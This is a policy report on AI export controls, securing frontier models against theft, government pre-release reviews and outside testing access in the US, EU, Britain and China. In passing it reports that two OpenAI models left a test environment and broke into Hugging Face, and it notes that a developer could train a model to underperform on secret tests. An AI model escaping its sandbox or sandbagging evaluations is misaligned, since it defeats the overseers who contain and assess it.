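In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Catalogue* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that China's test is whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreign use of a restricted model through an API, an app or a website does not meet this test, and neither does a light version that runs on a customer's own device. The American order of June, by contrast, restricted foreigners' use of two models even where no technology moved.

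| Case | United States | China, under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights | No general control; the January 2025 rule exempted open models | An export if the model is restricted, but with an automatic licence; free afterwards |
| A developer serves the model from a foreign data centre | No general control on the weights; the June order required a licence for two models | An export; an automatic licence is possible if the company uses its own cloud |
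| A foreign employee works on the model at home | An export to the employee's country if the technology is controlled; the June order barred foreign staff from two models | Probably not an export, because nothing crosses the border |

A Chinese company that publishes a restricted model exports it to the whole world at once, yet the spokesperson promised automatic licences for open-source releases, with approval almost as soon as the company reports them. Selling the same weights privately to one foreign company could require an ordinary licence. The policy makes sense if Beijing worries less about foreigners having the technology than about one foreign company owning it. Automatic licences would presumably not help a developer that had trained its model on core data, because nobody can license a prohibited export.

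In the second case, which is common in business, a Chinese developer rents servers in Malaysia to give nearby customers faster answers. The Chinese control covers copying a restricted model to the servers, but not the customers' questions. A developer that owns the cloud can expect an automatic licence. The position is unclear if an American or Malaysian company owns the servers, and EconoTimes, citing Reuters, said researchers at major Chinese laboratories were seeking guidance on this point. The American rule that took effect on 19 November may also require a licence for the chips, in which case the developer could need Chinese permission to send the weights and American permission to run them.

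In the third case, American controls depend on a person's nationality, while the Chinese ministry's depend on whether technology crosses the border. A German engineer who joins Alibaba in Hangzhou and learns how a restricted model works has not taken anything out of China. The technology may leave when the engineer goes home, but the spokesperson did not discuss foreign staff. China relies more on the travel restrictions it reportedly places on its own researchers. The American controls apply earlier but exclude people who never intend to leave.

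These choices suit what each country's companies sell. American developers earn money from closed models, so officials who fear foreign misuse have to restrict the service. Chinese companies attract foreign users with cheap services and free weights. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that the draft reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

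### Weights that anyone can download

Export controls cannot recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and banning further exports mainly inconveniences people who obey the ban. China accepts this by leaving published technology out of its draft. Supporters of controls can answer that the decision to publish a model needs the most careful review because it cannot be undone. Both positions are reasonable, since the first applies to published models and the second to unreleased ones.

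Opponents of controls sometimes go further and argue that they are pointless as long as any developer publishes its weights. Whether that is true depends on how far published models trail closed ones. If the gap is six months, restricting a closed model denies rivals its extra abilities for about that long. If open models can already do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests suggested in June, the restriction only inconveniences customers. Officials therefore need to compare closed models with downloadable ones on each dangerous ability, rather than rely on an overall ranking.

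Governments can also act at other points after a model is published, for example by restricting access to the chips needed to run it. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte when each is stored in four bits. Six chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each can hold it, and they fit in a single server. Chip controls would therefore not stop a foreign agency or a well-funded criminal group from running one copy. They would make it harder to serve millions of users, run thousands of agents at once or train a better successor.

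Access through an API is easier to control than a downloaded model or an exported chip. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts and change safeguards quickly, as Anthropic did with its new classifier. This is a reason to prefer closed services for the most dangerous abilities, although distillers can still copy those abilities and foreign users can lose access.

Export controls do little against someone who intends to break the law. A spy who steals weights won't apply for a licence, and a buyer who uses a false identity won't report a foreign nationality. Controls mostly affect companies that want to stay in business. They work best when a government wants those companies to stop a sale, delay a release or say where a model is going, and they cannot replace security measures against theft.

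### Are weights protected speech?

American developers who want to publish weights could also challenge a control in court under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech. Judges are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication, and a licence requirement for posting weights online would look much like one.

The closest precedents concern encryption software, which the United States once controlled as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court ruled that programmers use source code to exchange ideas and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling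 has no binding force. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

Neither case gives programmers complete freedom. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what a program does, apart from the ideas it expresses, if the rule serves a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary.

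The case for protecting weights as expression is weaker than it is for source code. A programmer can read source code and learn how its author solved a problem, but nobody learns a developer's ideas by reading 2 trillion numbers. A court might still see some expression in weights, because researchers study them to find out how models work and publish altered versions of them. It would probably give more protection to a paper that explains a training method, even though the method may be worth more to a rival than one finished model.

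The claim also depends on how the developer shares the model. Someone who posts weights publicly has a better argument than a company that sells a closed model privately to a foreign laboratory. An order like the one in June raises a different issue, because Anthropic was selling a service and not publishing a file. The company might argue that the order interfered with its users' right to receive information. Foreigners overseas generally cannot claim rights under the US Constitution, but Americans and most foreigners living in the country can.

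Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could defend a narrow rule with good evidence of danger. It would have more trouble defending a letter without details, or a size threshold that restricts a harmless translation model. A control is more likely to be upheld if it names a dangerous ability, relies on tests that a judge can examine, and gives the developer a prompt appeal.

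## Who must secure AI developers

Export controls only restrain companies that obey the law, so someone still has to protect the models from theft. The European Union requires developers to do this and can fine those that don't. The United States mostly offers help to developers that want it, while China relies on the influence its officials already have over private companies.

### European duties and fines

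The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to protect them against cyberattack. These models can do many kinds of tasks and are powerful enough that a failure could cause widespread harm. A 2025 code of practice includes security measures for their developers, and American companies have signed it, as OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* notes. The Act excludes national security uses, so each member state decides how to protect the models that its armed forces and intelligence services use for that purpose.

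The duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has had four main powers, which the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026) lists by article:

- to demand documents and information (Article 91)
- to evaluate a model and obtain access to it for that purpose (Article 92)
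- to order the developer to correct a problem (Article 93)
- to impose a fine (Article 101)

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The Office can also make a developer withdraw a model from the market, which might cost a large company more than the fine. Foreign developers that supply the European market have the same duties, including the American companies that own most of the strongest models.

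The AI Office can act only on failures it hears about. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a channel where companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about the developer's cybersecurity. People who work with a developer can report breaches confidentially.

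Under the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, the Office also receives serious incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk uses of AI but left the Office's new powers over general-purpose models intact.

The Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests can show whether a company has a security plan, but judging whether the plan would stop a foreign intelligence service takes specialists. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. RAND's level SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 at a single developer.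 Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom published a cyber security code for AI in 2025, and the European standards body ETSI based a standard on it. Britain's cybersecurity agency also joined the voluntary allied guidance on AI data that year. The government has had few British frontier developers to regulate, so much of its influence comes from partnerships between American companies and its AI Security Institute. If British companies build their planned sovereign model, the government will have to decide how much of the work of protecting the model to leave to them.

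Chinese officials can influence a developer's security without a law written for the purpose. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Officials can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration and government contracts to shape a company's conduct. They also influence who gets computing power and can tell a company what they expect. The Data Security Law may add formal duties, because its definition of data is broad enough to include model weights. A developer whose weights counted as "important data" would have to send risk assessments to its regulator.

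Two official phrases show that Chinese policy emphasises who controls AI systems. "Self-reliant and controllable" technology depends less on foreign suppliers and remains governable by China. "Safe, reliable, controllable", used especially of military AI, means that the state keeps final authority. Neither phrase specifies which attackers a developer should stop or how it should store its weights.

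If Anthropic is right that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded users' requests to Claude, state influence has not prevented serious lapses. But the Cairo Review argues that a full state takeover could drive away a laboratory's best researchers and make it answer to bureaucrats instead of customers. It predicts that Beijing will keep steering private developers because their energy and competition make them useful.

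### American offers of help

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI developers to protect their models from theft. Some US states have begun to regulate frontier AI, and OpenAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as building blocks for a federal framework. But state governments have no foreign intelligence services to warn companies that spies are targeting them.

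In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make developers of powerful models report safety tests and large computing clusters to the government. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to join voluntary programmes but does not require them to be licensed. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary approach may leave gaps if major companies decline to join.

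Three days later the president signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced an earlier memorandum on AI and national security. It gave the Department of War, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until 3 October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". The partnerships are meant to help secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. They may include:

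- sharing intelligence about threats
- staging joint mock attacks to find weaknesses
- helping companies vet their staff
- supporting security research that companies cannot do alone
- improving the physical and cyber security of data centres
- giving technical support like that available to defence contractors

Developers can refuse this help without penalty, and accepting it gives them no enforceable right to it. The work also depends on available funding, and the memorandum does not require agencies to publish what the partnerships achieve.

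The memorandum sets stricter rules for the government's own suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. These policies also require appropriate protection for the AI systems that agencies adopt, so a supplier with persistently poor security could lose its contracts. Developers without government contracts face no such penalty, even if a rival state would gain just as much from stealing their models.

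Government help with vetting could matter most for foreign employees. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that this help could let them keep working at American frontier developers. Developers must now judge an applicant's foreign ties largely from public records and interviews, while an intelligence agency may know whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the person. But the government's order to Anthropic, a week after the article, did not distinguish between trusted and untrusted foreign staff.

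The administration added a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in early October. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, says he thinks the industry can regulate itself effectively, but must also work with the government and others to ensure safety, security and public trust.

### The case for state protection

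Some people argue that the state must take over part of the defence of AI developers. They say that rival intelligence services target these companies, that the companies cannot match those services, and that the whole country suffers if a theft succeeds.

The evidence that intelligence services are interested in AI developers is strong but mostly indirect. During the Cold War, much of America's sensitive technology was inside government laboratories and military facilities. As Feith points out in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, much of it now belongs to private companies, which gives Chinese intelligence strong reason to target them. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites a former FBI director's statement that the bureau opened a new investigation related to Chinese espionage every 12 hours. That is about 730 investigations a year, but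 the figure covers every industry.

Arnold also cites a 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. The report also described an experiment in which attackers reconstructed a small model's design from a computer's power consumption. These examples show that developers are vulnerable, but not that a foreign service has exploited the weaknesses.

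Known cases are less conclusive. Arnold points to the indictment of Linwei Ding, whom a judge later acquitted of espionage. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) mentions unauthorised access to Anthropic's Mythos. Whoever gained access may not have copied the model's weights or worked for a state. RAND named no theft of weights by a foreign intelligence service, though such thefts would rarely become public.

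Companies can partly match foreign intelligence services. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, note that many frontier developers have large budgets, technical experts and strong commercial reasons to protect their property. But a company cannot intercept a foreign agency's messages or demand a job applicant's intelligence file. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* therefore recommends that the government share its intelligence and security experience with developers.

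But governments lose secrets too. Thieves have taken intelligence agencies' hacking tools and, as Lohn recalled, the personnel records of US government employees. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. This supports giving companies the help only governments can provide, but not moving every model into a government building.

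A company weighs the cost of a defence against its own possible losses and has little commercial reason to count the harm to everyone else. This familiar economic problem underlies the claim that the loss falls on the country. IFP (2025), a think tank, calls the industry's low spending on defence against states a market failure. Mitch and colleagues add that companies in a race may spend even less if they think their competitors are neglecting security.

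Suppose a new defence costs €2 billion and reduces the chance of theft by 20 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer €5 billion and everyone else in the country €20 billion. The expected benefits of the defence are:

Benefit to the company: 0.2 × €5 billion = €1 billion

Benefit to the whole country: 0.2 × (€5 billion + €20 billion) = €5 billion

Buying the defence would leave the company €1 billion worse off, so it would refuse, even though the country as a whole would gain €3 billion after the cost of the defence. A €600 million fine for refusing would be too small to change the company's decision. The government would have to require the defence, threaten the company with a loss of more than €1 billion, or pay more than half of the cost.

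In this example, the defence is worth buying only if everyone else would lose more than €5 billion, and nobody can reliably calculate that loss for a real model. Mitch and colleagues point out that security failures at AI companies have little history of causing serious public harm, unlike the risks that led governments to regulate nuclear power.

The harm probably also varies greatly between models. In *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, Covino and Delaney are most concerned about models that developers use internally before release. Rivals can already learn from the answers of a publicly sold model, and open-weight developers may soon match it. An unreleased model could give a thief abilities that nobody outside the company has seen, so public money would probably do more good protecting unreleased models than being spread across every commercial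 model.

The three claims support different government actions. If companies lack intelligence about foreign spies, agencies can share it. If companies can protect a model but have too little commercial reason to, the government can require or subsidise the work. Neither problem by itself requires the government to own the companies or run their research.

### Proposals for a stronger government role

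Mitch and colleagues compare four approaches. They studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The ratings in the table are their judgements rather than measurements.

| Approach | How it would work | What happens if a company fails | Security gained | Burden on companies |
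|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | A new law lets an institute in the Commerce Department inspect developers and test their defences | Penalties, publicity or suspension of operations | High | High |
| Rules for federal suppliers | Developers need security approval before agencies can use their AI | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | Companies agree on standards and pay outside auditors | Loss of the certificate, with publicity | Medium to low | Low |
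| Voluntary cooperation | Agencies share warnings, standards and expertise with willing companies | No formal penalty | Low | Low |

Mitch and colleagues consider legal standards the best way to enforce defences against hostile states, because the law would cover every high-risk developer. The European system resembles this approach, although its evaluation unit is still small. NSPM-11 mainly follows the voluntary approach, with some rules for federal suppliers. Inspections can also be combined with help, since an agency that finds a weakness could give the company classified information about how a foreign service exploits it.

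Arnold wants the government's role to grow with the danger of the model. Most low-risk models would face no regulation beyond limited public disclosure. Developers of intermediate models would have to publish safety information and undergo evaluations, and the state would enforce secrecy for weights and new algorithms. For the highest-risk models, the government would audit data centres, require security clearances for staff and classify both the models and the methods used to build them.

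Arnold would set the thresholds according to abilities such as strategic planning, independent decision-making and keeping to a goal when someone tries to interfere. These abilities indicate danger better than a model's size does, but developers may discover them only after training. A spy could already have copied the weights by then, and Arnold notes that a secure data centre takes years to build. Officials would therefore have to classify some models based on forecasts of their abilities, and developers would sometimes pay for strict security that a model turned out not to need.

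More recent proposals also give the government a larger role. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that can impose civil penalties. It also wants companies to report security incidents, because checks before a model's release do not prevent every break-in.

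*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US agencies define hazard levels and the safeguards for each within six months. Independent examiners would then work inside AI companies, as government inspectors already do inside weapons factories. The examiners could see whether staff followed security rules day to day, which an annual audit might miss. But they would need access to valuable secrets, which would give foreign intelligence services more people to try to recruit.

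The First Amendment may limit what the US government can classify. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint. They think the amendment probably protects algorithms but not model weights. Arnold proposes classifying both, so the part covering weights could survive a legal challenge even if the rest did not.

Mark and Scher also argue that an agency's authority must come from Congress, and they treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent. Legislation is therefore a sounder basis for strict controls than an executive order, although Congress would act more slowly and still have to respect the First Amendment.

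### Slower research, secrecy and power

Mitch and colleagues warn that strict security rules could slow American developers while Chinese competitors work under looser ones. The delay may be worthwhile if it stops rivals from stealing the results. A developer benefits from losing a month of research if that prevents the theft of a six-month lead, but the same delay achieves much less if its ideas leak anyway through a former employee. Governments can limit the delay by reserving the strictest rules for models and methods that a rival could not easily obtain elsewhere.

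Large companies can afford security more easily. Hiring 100 security specialists at $300,000 a year each costs $30 million a year, which is 0.15 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion but 30 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to a company's risk and means. These can conflict, because a small company with a dangerous model may be unable to afford adequate protection. Subsidies or a shared secure data centre would suit that company better than weaker rules, because its small size does not make its model less attractive to thieves.

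Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether protection works. Arnold has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy can do, but still thinks transparency cannot protect developers from espionage. To hold a company to account, outsiders need to know which standard applies, whether the company meets it and who checks. Governments could publish this without revealing particular weaknesses. Whistleblower protection, which Mitch and colleagues include in their model of legal standards, would let employees tell an inspector about failures the company had used secrecy rules to hide.

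The danger of concentrated power is harder to remove, because protection gives the state information about developers and influence over them. The Cairo Review describes how reporting requirements could lead to conditions on a model's use and then to close military involvement. It predicts that American developers will remain privately owned but increasingly resemble defence contractors. A company that relies on the government for staff vetting, threat warnings and secure data centres may find it harder to refuse its demands.

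In its dispute with the Department of War in early 2026, Anthropic accepted national security work but refused to support mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Under NSPM-11, agencies must now end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but a developer might refuse lawful uses as well.

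The Center for American Progress objects that President Trump has already taken control of releasing powerful new models, in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. An agency can warn a developer about a spy without deciding whether the developer may sell its model. Keeping these tasks in separate agencies would make it harder for officials to withhold protection to win a dispute over a model's use.

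The Cairo Review describes how closer cooperation with the state may increase the threat to AI developers that it is meant to reduce. Even separate agencies could not fully solve this problem. The Review cites reports that the NSA has used Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, and NSPM-11 gives the same agency a part in protecting American developers. Giving the NSA both roles has practical advantages, because its knowledge of attacks is useful for defence. But Chinese officials have good reason to treat a company that supplies such a model as part of the American security system, and so to spy on it more.

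## Who may examine and use the strongest models

Keeping thieves away from a model does not make a country secure if its government can't find out what the model can do, or if its hospitals and banks can't use it to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. Three groups want access to the strongest models, for different reasons:

- Governments want to inspect a new model, ideally before its release, to learn what criminals or rival states could do with it.
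- Outside testers, such as universities and specialist companies, want to check what a developer says about its model's safety and security.
- Countries want to be customers, with a service that their ministries and businesses can rely on for years.

A country whose government can test models before release can still lose the ability to use them. British officials test American models before release, but British customers lost access to Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, along with everyone else.

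### Executive Order 14409, step by step

American officials were testing new models before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024 to the Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. The Congressional Research Service notes that the testing agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results.

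President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 added the intelligence agencies. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
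2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is likely to qualify.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA.
4. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

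The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the public must wait after that. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners had two weeks, the public would get the model 44 days after officials first saw it. That is about a quarter to a half of the three-to-six-month lead that DeepSeek's researchers reportedly think American developers have. The delay may hurt developers less than this suggests, because rivals can't distil a model before they can send it questions.

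A leaked earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum needed for a cyber review or just what negotiators could agree on. It also asks whether officials may examine only the ability under review or anything they choose.

The order also treats access as a form of defence. It directed CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

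The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so a model dangerous mainly in biology could escape designation. It also tests one model at a time, but De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that risks increasingly come from several models working together and using outside tools. A model might score below the threshold alone but above it once a skilled operator connects it to better software.

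### A finished framework that nobody has published

The order gave officials until 1 August to agree on a voluntary framework for these reviews. They met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the White House planned to meet industry on 4 August to discuss the framework.

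Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported after that meeting, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. This would spare small developers a review they could hardly afford. But no one can recall an open model after its release, so if a cheap one ever developed strong cyber skills, a review before release would matter more for it than for a closed model.

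The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that only large companies had read the rules and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The large companies can plan their tests and release dates around rules that newcomers have to guess.

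By 13 October the White House had still not published the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the uncertainties, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters most to Britain, whose testing depends on American companies' willingness to cooperate.

The administration has also sought commitments outside the framework. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws but leaves enforcement to the companies. Days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge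 of the new Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

### Is it licensing in all but name?

Trump's order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, but critics think the government created both parts of a licensing system within a month of his signing it: a requirement that companies get permission to act, and a penalty for acting without it.

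The June order against Anthropic is the evidence for the penalty. Officials had tried and failed to stop the company from releasing Fable 5, and three days after the release they forced the model off the market. OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June provides the evidence for permission. The company had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it limited the model to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

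The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It describes the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner wrote both this article and the October list of open questions, so the two are not independent. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June shutdown the worst version of licensing, because it came after the release and followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

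Defenders of the scheme can reply that a developer who refuses a review breaks no law. The order cites no statute that would let the government require permits, and Just Security expects courts would quickly block any attempt to require them without one. Developers may also want to take part because they could tell customers that a model had completed the government's review, and RUSI notes that early cooperation can help a company win government contracts. De Mooy, a critic of the secrecy, accepts that governments have reviewed technologies with military uses for decades and that some technical details should stay classified.

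The reply is right about the law, but a company that expects an order like Anthropic's still has good reason to accept a request it could legally refuse. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, and a court case would probably have lasted much longer. The scheme is not a licensing system in law, but it worked like one for OpenAI in June. Two cases in one month do not prove that it will always do so. If a developer declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences, that would be better evidence that it does not.

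Officials need to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and a rival could learn which weaknesses worry the NSA. But they do not need to hide the kinds of ability that trigger a review, how long a review may last or how a company can appeal. De Mooy notes that the American government long published the length of encryption key that required an export licence, while keeping its methods of assessment classified.

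De Mooy would let a developer release its model when the review period ends unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it. Officials could then no longer delay a release simply by not deciding. De Mooy also wants written reasons for each decision, an appeal to another authority, annual figures on reviews and published criteria for trusted partners. About 100 organisations had early access by August, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had chosen them.

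### Inspection in Europe, Britain and China

The European Union, Britain and China also examine models, but they differ in what prompts an examination and whether a developer can refuse.

| Government | What prompts an examination | Can the developer refuse? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A classified score for cyber ability | Yes, in law | The order, but not the framework |
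| European Union | Doubts about compliance, or signs of systemic risk | No, if it supplies the EU market | The law and the code of practice |
| United Kingdom | An agreement with the developer | Yes | Whatever the institute and the developer agree to publish |
| China | A plan to offer the model to the Chinese public | Only by not offering it | The rules and the standard for the tests |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but a company can estimate it before training begins, whereas it can't calculate in advance how a model will score on a secret test.

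If a developer's documents don't settle a matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and a company that refuses access risks a fine, which it can challenge in court. By contrast, the American letter of 12 June cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern.

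The EU's powers cover only models supplied in the EU, so a developer can avoid them by not supplying a model there. They also do not give the Office a fixed period of access before every release.

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel developers to cooperate. It relies on its technical skill, which gives companies a reason to grant it access to their models. In November 2024, it and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had examined before release. The institute might not see a company's next model if it criticises the company too harshly, though the company would lose expert testers and attract suspicion if it stopped cooperating.

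Since August 2023, China has required companies to file generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public, if the services could influence public opinion. Guidance from 2024 tells companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The risks include discrimination and false information, but the first group concerns content that violates "core socialist values". An app that only uses another company's filed model can go through a simpler registration. These procedures are separate from the export registration that began in October 2026.

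The Chinese filing system gives officials reliable information about what a chatbot tells the public, but much less information about a model that a company uses only internally, even if that model is very good at breaking into computers.

### How much outside testers need to see

Outside testers often lack both the legal powers and the influence of a government. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give them "appropriate access" but does not define the term, and RUSI found no shared understanding of how much access is enough. Some security researchers in the companies' special-access programmes do not know exactly which version of a model they have received.

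The version a tester receives matters because a commercial model usually combines trained weights with filters that block dangerous requests. If the model refuses to help with a break-in, it may be unable to help, or it may be able to but have a filter that another attacker could get around. The tester can tell which only by also trying the model without its filters. Looking for hidden behaviour in the weights, rather than in the answers, requires even deeper access.

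More access also increases the risk of theft or misuse. RUSI suggests applying ordinary information security rules. Testers should receive only the access they need, for a limited time, in an environment that the developer controls. A tester who wants to study the weights could run approved experiments on the developer's servers and take away only the results.

Testing before release has limits. RUSI notes that developers accept that many tests use harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, and that the results depend on the software around the model. OpenAI recognised part of this problem in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages so that people could study each version before the next came out. Companies used to choose such stages themselves.

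### Inspectors as targets

A government that inspects models collects information that other governments want. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies that take part in the American reviews may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of mock attacks. A spy who obtained the answers could learn how to improve a rival model or which prompts defeat the reviewed model's safeguards. The Treasury's clearinghouse would add information about unrepaired software flaws.

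Every additional holder of a secret adds to the risk. Suppose a developer and three governments hold the same file, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing it within a year. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 18.5 per cent

If the developer alone held the file, the chance would be 5 per cent. The real figures are unknown, but the calculation shows why inspectors should avoid making copies. They can test most abilities by sending questions to a model on the developer's servers. The order helps by subjecting the government's access to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk, but the details are presumably in the unpublished framework.

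### A discovery shared with one government first

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide which governments to tell after their researchers, while testing unreleased models, separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

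The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect users of those algorithms everywhere. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography over several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

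The first public news of the problem was confusing. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA cited private disclosures by AI companies on 2 December when it urged that the move be accelerated immediately. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, but the companies say that attack is unrelated. Cryptocurrency prices plunged while even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger.

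There were good reasons to tell few people. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and allow time for a repair. But a widely used cryptographic algorithm has no single maker who can repair it for everyone, and each person who learns the method could leak it. The American government could also check the findings and had authority over the companies' most sensitive customers.

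But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it stands to gain from knowing about a weakness before other countries have replaced the affected systems. There is no public evidence that the NSA used these findings in that way, and it issued its warning before the companies published their statement. Still, other governments had to trust the NSA's judgement about what they needed to know.

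The public advice reduced this disadvantage. A bank in Indonesia can move to post-quantum cryptography without knowing which older algorithm is weak. But it can't tell which systems to replace first, and this may matter when the whole job takes years. A fairer arrangement would give trusted cybersecurity agencies in other countries enough detail to set priorities without revealing the method of attack.

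### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

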